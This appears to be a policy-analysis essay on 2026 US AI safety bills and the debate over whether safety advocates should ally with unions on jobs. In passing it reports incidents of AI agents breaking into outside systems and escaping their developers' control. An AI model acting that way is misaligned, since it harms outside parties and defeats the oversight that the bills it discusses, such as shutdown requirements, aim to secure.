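The sponsors lost no labor support when they dropped the workforce title. Unions had already rejected the draft over preemption, and the title's layoff notice and studies had not changed their minds. The narrower preemption in the July bill won over some of the safety groups. In her release, Trahan announced a "broad coalition" and quoted ten statements of support, none from a union. Encode, which had run a petition against Trahan in the spring, called the revision "very much a step in the right direction"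 but said that important issues remained. Charlie Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the July bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced. Even Anton Leicht, who had criticized the safety groups for siding with labor, thought the bill was worth pursuing.

### Three stronger safety bills

Safety proposals became stricter in the autumn, after more incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

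The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released, and it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban is the closest any of the three bills comes to reserving work for people, and it would do so for AI researchers, for safety reasons.

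When Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act, she spoke of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and neither she nor her co-sponsors mentioned jobs. But she adopted a position that unions had been pressing all year, calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The joint letter that the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed in the spring used almost the same words. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

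Labor deserves some of the credit for the change on preemption, along with the governors, state legislators and child-safety groups who wanted the same thing. The change is the best evidence in the federal bills that the alliance influenced a safety proposal, though it concerned states' powers rather than workers. Obernolte, who co-wrote the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one, but Trahan has said they are still talking. If the change on preemption is why he has not signed on, the coalition has made the FRONTIER Act more acceptable to its own side but harder to pass with Republican votes.

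Smaller safety bills also leave out jobs. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In June, Lieu was among the Democrats who rejected Trahan's draft after months of consulting labor, but his own bill covers only one safety duty.

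### The bills side by side

A dash means that the public descriptions of a bill leave the point open, not that the answer is "none". This distinction matters most for endorsers, because sponsors choose whom to quote and a group can lobby for a bill without appearing in its announcement.

| Bill and sponsors | Catastrophic-risk provisions | Worker provisions | Preemption | Union endorsers | Safety-group endorsers | Status |
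|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Mandatory federal testing | None, but labor-market harm is a tested risk | None | — | Favorable review by a MIRI author | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley, Warner) | — | Quarterly reports on AI's job effects | — | — | — | Introduced November 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Ability to shut down models | — | — | — | — | Introduced July 2026 |
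| FRONTIER Act, July version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Draft's workforce title left out | Narrower than in the June draft | None quoted by Trahan | Encode and others, with reservations | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Evaluations; power to block models | — | Stronger state laws stay | — | — | Proposed by December 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | — | Industry-funded training, benefits and jobs | — | AFT, Teamsters, a grocery workers' local | — | Introduced September 2026 |
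| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | — | 52 weeks of benefits if joblessness jumps | — | — | — | Introduced October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Federal standards and testing; limits on pace | — | Stronger state laws stay | — | — | Draft, November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal approval before release | — | Stronger state laws stay | — | — | Introduced December 2026 |

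The unions in the table support a bill about work, and the safety groups support bills about frontier models. At the state level, unions at least registered support for other groups' safety bills, as the California federation did for SB 53.

### How much the missing trade proves

These texts contain no evidence that a safety clause was given up for a worker clause. Trahan's office said it rewrote the June draft to narrow preemption and sharpen the rules on audits and reporting, and did not mention a deal with labor. That omission is some evidence against such a trade, because the rewrite involved seven weeks of real negotiation.

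This is weak evidence, however. Only the FRONTIER Act has gone through several public versions, and a single text cannot show what its sponsor left out. If a member of Congress left a shutdown duty out of one of the other bills because a union disliked it, there would be no earlier public draft to compare. Lobbyists and staff might know, but they would have little reason to disclose it.

Legislators also tend to make trades late. Wiener removed the audits from SB 53 only days before the final votes. The bills in Congress are not near that stage. By September 17, 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, including one with audits and incident reports for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). All the bills in the table will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Their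 sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, where unions will have more influence than in this one.

The bills are better evidence against a different kind of crowding out, in which attention to jobs leaves lawmakers with no interest in catastrophe. Between late September and early December 2026, members proposed Kelly's and Wyden's worker bills, the SAFE AI and MONITOR acts and the revised FRONTIER Act, so interest in both subjects was growing at the same time. The two could still compete once leaders have to choose which bill gets a vote. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, found Democrats putting forward a "plethora" of ideas before the midterms, each presented as the way to regulate AI. If the party ends up passing one large AI law, a training fund would be much easier to agree on than a power to block models.

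### What else has held the safety bills back

The better-documented pressure on safety bills has come from companies. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many safety advocates also criticized the draft. Anthropic had earlier helped reshape SB 1047 in California. Sponsors value its help because it is one of the few companies these laws would bind, which gives it considerable power over their contents.

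Republican senators also blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hawley's testing bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, the main supporter of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Hawley is also a Republican and argued for the bill partly on labor-market grounds, but it is still pending.

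Some of the delay has been routine for Congress. Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was on recess until September 14 when news came out early that month of another escape by OpenAI's agents. In October, a bill that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was reportedly preparing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, seemed far from agreement. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three December proposals, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

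The executive branch has also given Congress a reason to wait. On September 29 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies comply, opponents of the FRONTIER Act can argue that Congress no longer needs to require audits, although a president can withdraw a deadline much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

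## The dispute over a broad coalition

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Anton Leicht advised people worried about AI catastrophes not to build a popular movement and urged AI safety funders to keep their distance from anyone who tried. He makes the most developed case against the strategy that Alex McCoy and others recommend.

Leicht counts genuine public support as one of the AI safety field's two main assets, along with the credibility of its experts, but he objects to organizing that support into a movement. He thinks a movement would have to recruit through other grievances, such as job loss, and would stick to fixed demands while good policy kept changing. He expects that more popular causes would then take it over, and that lawmakers would discount it because it looked manufactured.

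### Recruiting through other grievances

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can attract enough people to form a movement, because they have had plenty of publicity, including magazine covers, and still have not caught on as a political platform. Leicht thinks a popular campaign would therefore have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies, and make very simple claims.

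His opponents mostly agree but see this as a reason to go ahead. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the older daughter is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" toward people with worries like these. McCoy follows an old left-wing organizing rule of putting the people most affected at the center because they will fight hardest.

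In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI says people were wrong to advise his group to talk about current issues instead of extinction. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. That is a strong result for an openly frightening message. But ControlAI persuaded those lawmakers mostly through cold emails and briefings, so the result is little evidence of whether the same message would get the public to turn out. Backing a campaign also commits a lawmaker to less than voting for a bill.

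Both sides may also overrate economic grievances as a way to mobilize people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study covering several countries, tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action. A jobs campaign could therefore win support for its policies but discourage people from acting on it.

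Turnout would be a good test of Leicht's premise and Sherman's plan. Both would look right if events about jobs and data centers regularly drew far more people than events about superintelligence. There is little evidence so far. In March 2026 Spitfire News counted more than fifty people at a Humans First town hall about everyday worries over AI, held in a Manhattan church. Nearly everyone raised a hand when an organizer asked who was concerned about mass surveillance, and an engineering student talked about losing entry-level jobs. The protest outside Anthropic's office the same month, with signs about superintelligence, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The two events were in different cities and had different purposes, but the town hall, which had the broader agenda, was not obviously bigger.

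Experiments can also help if they measure action instead of concern. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial on how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post against leading with catastrophe, recommends the trial to campaigners.

### Fixed demands and changing policy

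Leicht thinks people who join a movement commit themselves to a few specific demands and treat any change as betrayal. AI safety policy has to change often, because the technology does. He gave the example of a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 or a rule for models trained with 10^25 operations, either of which would be unworkable today. The rules that legislators have been willing to pass, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are too modest to rally anyone.

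He also pointed out that AI safety campaigners have no figures that show whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and keep their supporters, because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying.

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on AI activism, told Transformer that the climate movement offers a more hopeful comparison. Some climate groups work on public opinion, others on local campaigns, shareholder votes or elections. They disagree about a great deal but hold together because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She thought a movement needs a shared goal more than a fixed list of policies, though she wondered whether people worried about copyright, data centers and superintelligence could ever agree on a goal.

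A large membership group that changed its demands as the technology changed, and kept its members, would be evidence against Leicht's view. Encode moved from a petition against Lori Trahan in the spring of 2026 to a qualified welcome for her July bill, but a small organization can change position easily. Randi Weingarten, who leads a large union, is a more interesting case. She opened an academy with AI companies' money in July 2025 and demanded a pause on the most dangerous systems in December 2026. She made that demand in her personal newsletter, so her members haven't yet had to accept or reject it. Leicht's view would gain support if campaigners kept asking for a rule that their own experts had given up on.

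### Takeover by more popular causes

Leicht's third worry, that jobs will crowd out safety, predates his writing about movements. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he predicted in February 2025 that jobs would come to dominate AI policy, because voters notice unemployment and vote on it, and politicians of both parties have long practice in talking about it. He expected the first question at every press conference on AI to be about work. Safety advocates would then have three options, all of which he thought risky: side with threatened workers, as they had with SAG-AFTRA on SB 1047; side with the technologists who take AI's power seriously; or stay out of the fight. Siding with workers would make it harder to persuade a government friendly to the industry, and staying out might leave safety with no political sponsor.

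That June, Leicht added that politicians wanted to act on AI and jobs but had no workable policy to adopt. In *AI & Jobs*, he argued that a universal basic income is unpopular and would not restore the leverage people get from being needed at work. He thought few voters would want a free share of computing power, and companies facing foreign competitors would find ways around rules that keep people in jobs. He expected politicians to turn to familiar ideas such as tariffs or limits on port automation, and AI experts to lose their place as advisers.

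Leicht made a sharper version of this argument in *Press Play To Continue*, written in March 2026, days after Sanders announced his data-center moratorium. He argued that a broad coalition is much better at blocking a law, as in 2025, than at passing one. In his view, groups with bigger constituencies than the safety movement would decide the details of a law to pause AI. He also thought that moderates who borrowed from Sanders would adopt his rhetoric about jobs but not about catastrophe.

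*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies point by point. It calls Leicht's prediction oddly specific, because it requires safety advocates to have enough power to make a pause popular but too little to influence what it contained. It also argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, and that "the winning move is to get involved to try and steer it". McCoy makes a similar argument about Congress, warning that if the safety movement will not engage in politics, "its concerns will be left out."

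Leicht replied in the same exchange that he also expects the movement to happen. He doubts that safety advocates can steer it precisely enough to get the policies they need, and thinks they could easily damage their own cause by joining. A reader then pointed out that Sanders's bill already bans exports of AI chips to countries without laws against existential risks, the kind of clause Leicht expected to be dropped. The point is fair, but Leicht was predicting what would survive the final bargaining, and the bill is not close to that stage.

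Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that the safety side of such an alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. He mentioned arguments over how much water data centers use.

The clearest evidence for Leicht would be labor's allies keeping a worker clause and dropping the testing rules in a final negotiation, and the clearest evidence against him would be a union holding up its own bill until the audits were restored. Neither has happened with a federal bill so far. Kelly's workers' fund partly fits his prediction about moderates, because it addresses jobs but not catastrophe. But the sponsors of the MONITOR and SAFE AI acts, which appeared within months of it, did the reverse.

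### Whether organized support counts for less

Leicht attributes the 99–1 vote against the 2025 moratorium to senators' belief that the opposition was spontaneous. In his view, policymakers do not care much about the 5,000 votes of an anti-AI group. They treat the group as a sign of a wider mood, which it no longer is if someone has paid to assemble it. Had safety groups spent the previous year organizing the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have traced the opposition's phone calls to them. He added that senior Trump administration officials were already watching where safety money went.

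Humans First has since tried something close to what he described. It recruited Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Steve Bannon's show, and Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, as well as left-wing organizers like McCoy. An organizer told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group before it became independent.

The accusations followed quickly. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety work. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First fake grassroots, and Curtis's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) made a similar charge in July. These partisan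 attacks do not prove anything about what the group's supporters believe, but Leicht predicted them. By August, a source familiar with the administration was saying that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

The industry's allies were already charging that opposition to AI was manufactured three months before Humans First began posting, though. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. If opponents will call any support manufactured, a campaigner has less to lose by organizing it.

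There is also some evidence of influence. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that in 2025, before Humans First appeared, the White House revised an executive order after a backlash from Trump's base. In 2026 Kremer's coalition argued with Sacks over how strictly to regulate AI models' hacking abilities, and Kremer claimed a pared-back oversight order as a win. The first episode supports Leicht's argument, because the pressure did not come from a safety group. The second is weak evidence either way, because Kremer had a strong incentive to call any outcome a victory.

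His premise would gain support if members of Congress or their staff gave a group's funding as the reason for ignoring constituents' calls. A legislator who knew where Humans First came from and still changed a vote at its urging would undermine it. In Florida, Kremer led a group to the office of the House speaker, Daniel Perez, to demand a vote on an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis. Perez still refused to hold one, but he may simply have disliked the bill.

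### Narrow groups, including unions

Leicht recommended organizations that each speak for one constituency or issue, instead of a movement. His model was Encode, which combined its standing as a youth group with work on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He suggested similar groups for labor and for artists and copyright. Such a group has a settled purpose, so other causes are less likely to take it over, and a protester's misbehavior elsewhere will not discredit it.

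This is also an alliance with people who care about something else. A safety group that works with an artists' organization depends on the artists' interest in copyright, just as Sherman's plan depends on parents' interest in their children. The difference is that nobody expects the artists to become safety activists or adopt a common list of demands. McCoy could accept much of this, since the allies he wants include unions that will keep their own agendas.

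Leicht's proposal has a weakness by his own standards. He thinks narrow groups are safer partly because people would not identify them as primarily about safety. If safety donors set up or paid for such a group, a reporter could find out, and the group would then look more manufactured than Humans First, which named its incubator when asked. An established union is much less exposed to this risk because it had members, dues and elected officers long before superintelligence became a concern.

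Participants in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, had already debated whether unions would use their power for safety. They mostly had in mind unions of AI companies' own employees. The opening post argued that regulation is often weak, while a unionized workforce has leverage over what a company does. One skeptic replied that unions put their members first, citing fossil-fuel, police and longshore unions as examples of unions whose interests differ from everyone else's. A union at an AI company, the skeptic argued, might want its employer to sell as much AI as possible. Another skeptic, who had talked to staff at the major laboratories, thought the staff cared less about safety than their managers did.

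In the best answer in that thread, a participant argued that a company releasing a powerful AI keeps much of the gain while everybody shares the danger, so its managers will take more risk than the public would want. A worker without stock options gains less from speed and may lose a job to the AI. Even a union that never discussed safety could help by winning job security, because employees who are hard to fire can report dangers more freely. But the participant also saw serious obstacles. American union membership is low, a union that wins 49 percent of a workplace vote gets no legal standing, and a slowdown at one unionized company would help its non-union rivals. The participant suggested instead an association of AI workers across companies, modeled on the atomic scientists' federation.

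The tech workers whose pressure led OpenAI's Greg Brockman to withdraw his donation to Leading the Future looked much more like that association than like a union. Outside the AI companies, the skeptics' doubt applies well to the building trades' position on data centers but poorly to SB 1047, which the Iron Workers supported without any obvious benefit to their members.

### One problem or several

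Some of Leicht's critics reject his division between the main cause and the popular ones. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centers "symptoms". He told Transformer that the disease is a group of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives trying to amass enormous power in their companies, and he thinks people who fear extinction are looking at the same disease from another angle. The article that quotes him treats loss of control as an extension of job displacement and concentrated power. On this view, people who start by worrying about their own jobs can come to fear catastrophe as part of the same concern.

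Leicht's own essay on jobs gives this some support. He wrote that people whose work nobody needs have much less leverage over governments and corporations, and that a government could stop paying their basic income. If he is right, job losses would leave the public less able to stop a company from taking a dangerous risk.

A law that addresses one of these problems may not help with the other, and could make it worse. Taxing AI companies and sharing the money would reduce inequality without making any model easier to control. A license that only the largest developers could afford might make models safer but concentrate power further. Some rules serve both aims, including independent audits, which give outsiders access to the company, and limits on fully automated AI research.

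If the critics are right, people who join AI campaigns because of their work should come to support safety rules for their own sake, as Weingarten has, and keep supporting them after their demands are met. Otherwise, unions and artists will stop campaigning once they have a contract clause or a retraining fund. Daniel Kwan expects something like this among creators once executives settle the copyright dispute.

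### Campaigning on jobs while fearing extinction

Another objection is that campaigners who mainly fear that AI will kill everyone may mislead voters by talking about layoffs.

Much depends on whether the campaigner believes the claim about jobs. Plenty of people think AI will put many workers out of a job and could also end in catastrophe. A campaigner who believes both and talks to office workers about layoffs is choosing an emphasis, as politicians do. Nothing she says is false, and her listeners can judge the argument without knowing what else worries her.

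She can still mislead them through what she asks for. If she tells people that they may lose their jobs and then asks them to support a kill switch, they may assume that the switch will protect their jobs, which it won't. Engagious's message comes close to this because it opens with jobs but includes no demands on workers' behalf. But the script also includes an open warning of catastrophe, so listeners can tell what the kill switch is for. Humans First was also open in Manhattan, where organizers told the audience that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

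A name like that of Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC can be harder to defend because no script comes with it to explain the group's aims. A reporter can find out in minutes that the nonprofit behind the PAC advocates AI safety and stronger oversight, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes. But a voter who sees only the name at the end of an advertisement would guess that the group is about employment.

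A campaigner who doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, but says it will because the line polls well, is in a much worse position. He is lying about the evidence, and people may choose a career or a candidate because of what he says. Almost anyone who read aloud the sample script in the Blue Rose deck, which includes an unsourced forecast of job losses, would be in this position. A campaigner who has never looked into the question is not much better off, because the economics is so unsettled.

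Several people in the movement object to disguise on principle. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum post, recommends that people work on what they believe in "and do so honestly", and supports a movement that engages everyone but rejects pretending. A commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply to one of Leicht's earlier essays, accepted that preventing AI from killing people might be an unsexy message but said it was still what they cared about. Leicht made a practical argument in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, warning in May 2025 that transparent political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties.

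Leicht's strategy also raises a question of candor. In *Seductive Salience*, an April 2026 essay, he conceded that getting Sanders to talk about AI safety "sounds a lot like success", but argued that public attention leads to imprecise laws. He would rather industry and safety groups used their political money to keep frontier regulation out of campaigns for a while, so that experts and officials could reach a compromise. He admitted that the democratic objection keeps him up at night, but answered that elected officials may work out a solution first and let voters judge the result. But voters will find it hard to judge a compromise if both sides have paid to keep it out of the election. Sherman, whatever the merits of the side issues he raises, wants voters to hear about the danger.

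A safety group's candor matters most to its allies. A voter who supports a good bill for the wrong reason loses little, but a union that lends its lobbyists to a safety group needs to know whether the group would accept a senator's offer to pass the bill's audit requirements without its layoff-notice requirement. Even a group that sincerely cares about jobs might accept. If it would, it can tell the union before the union joins, and the union can decide whether to seek the layoff notice in a separate bill.
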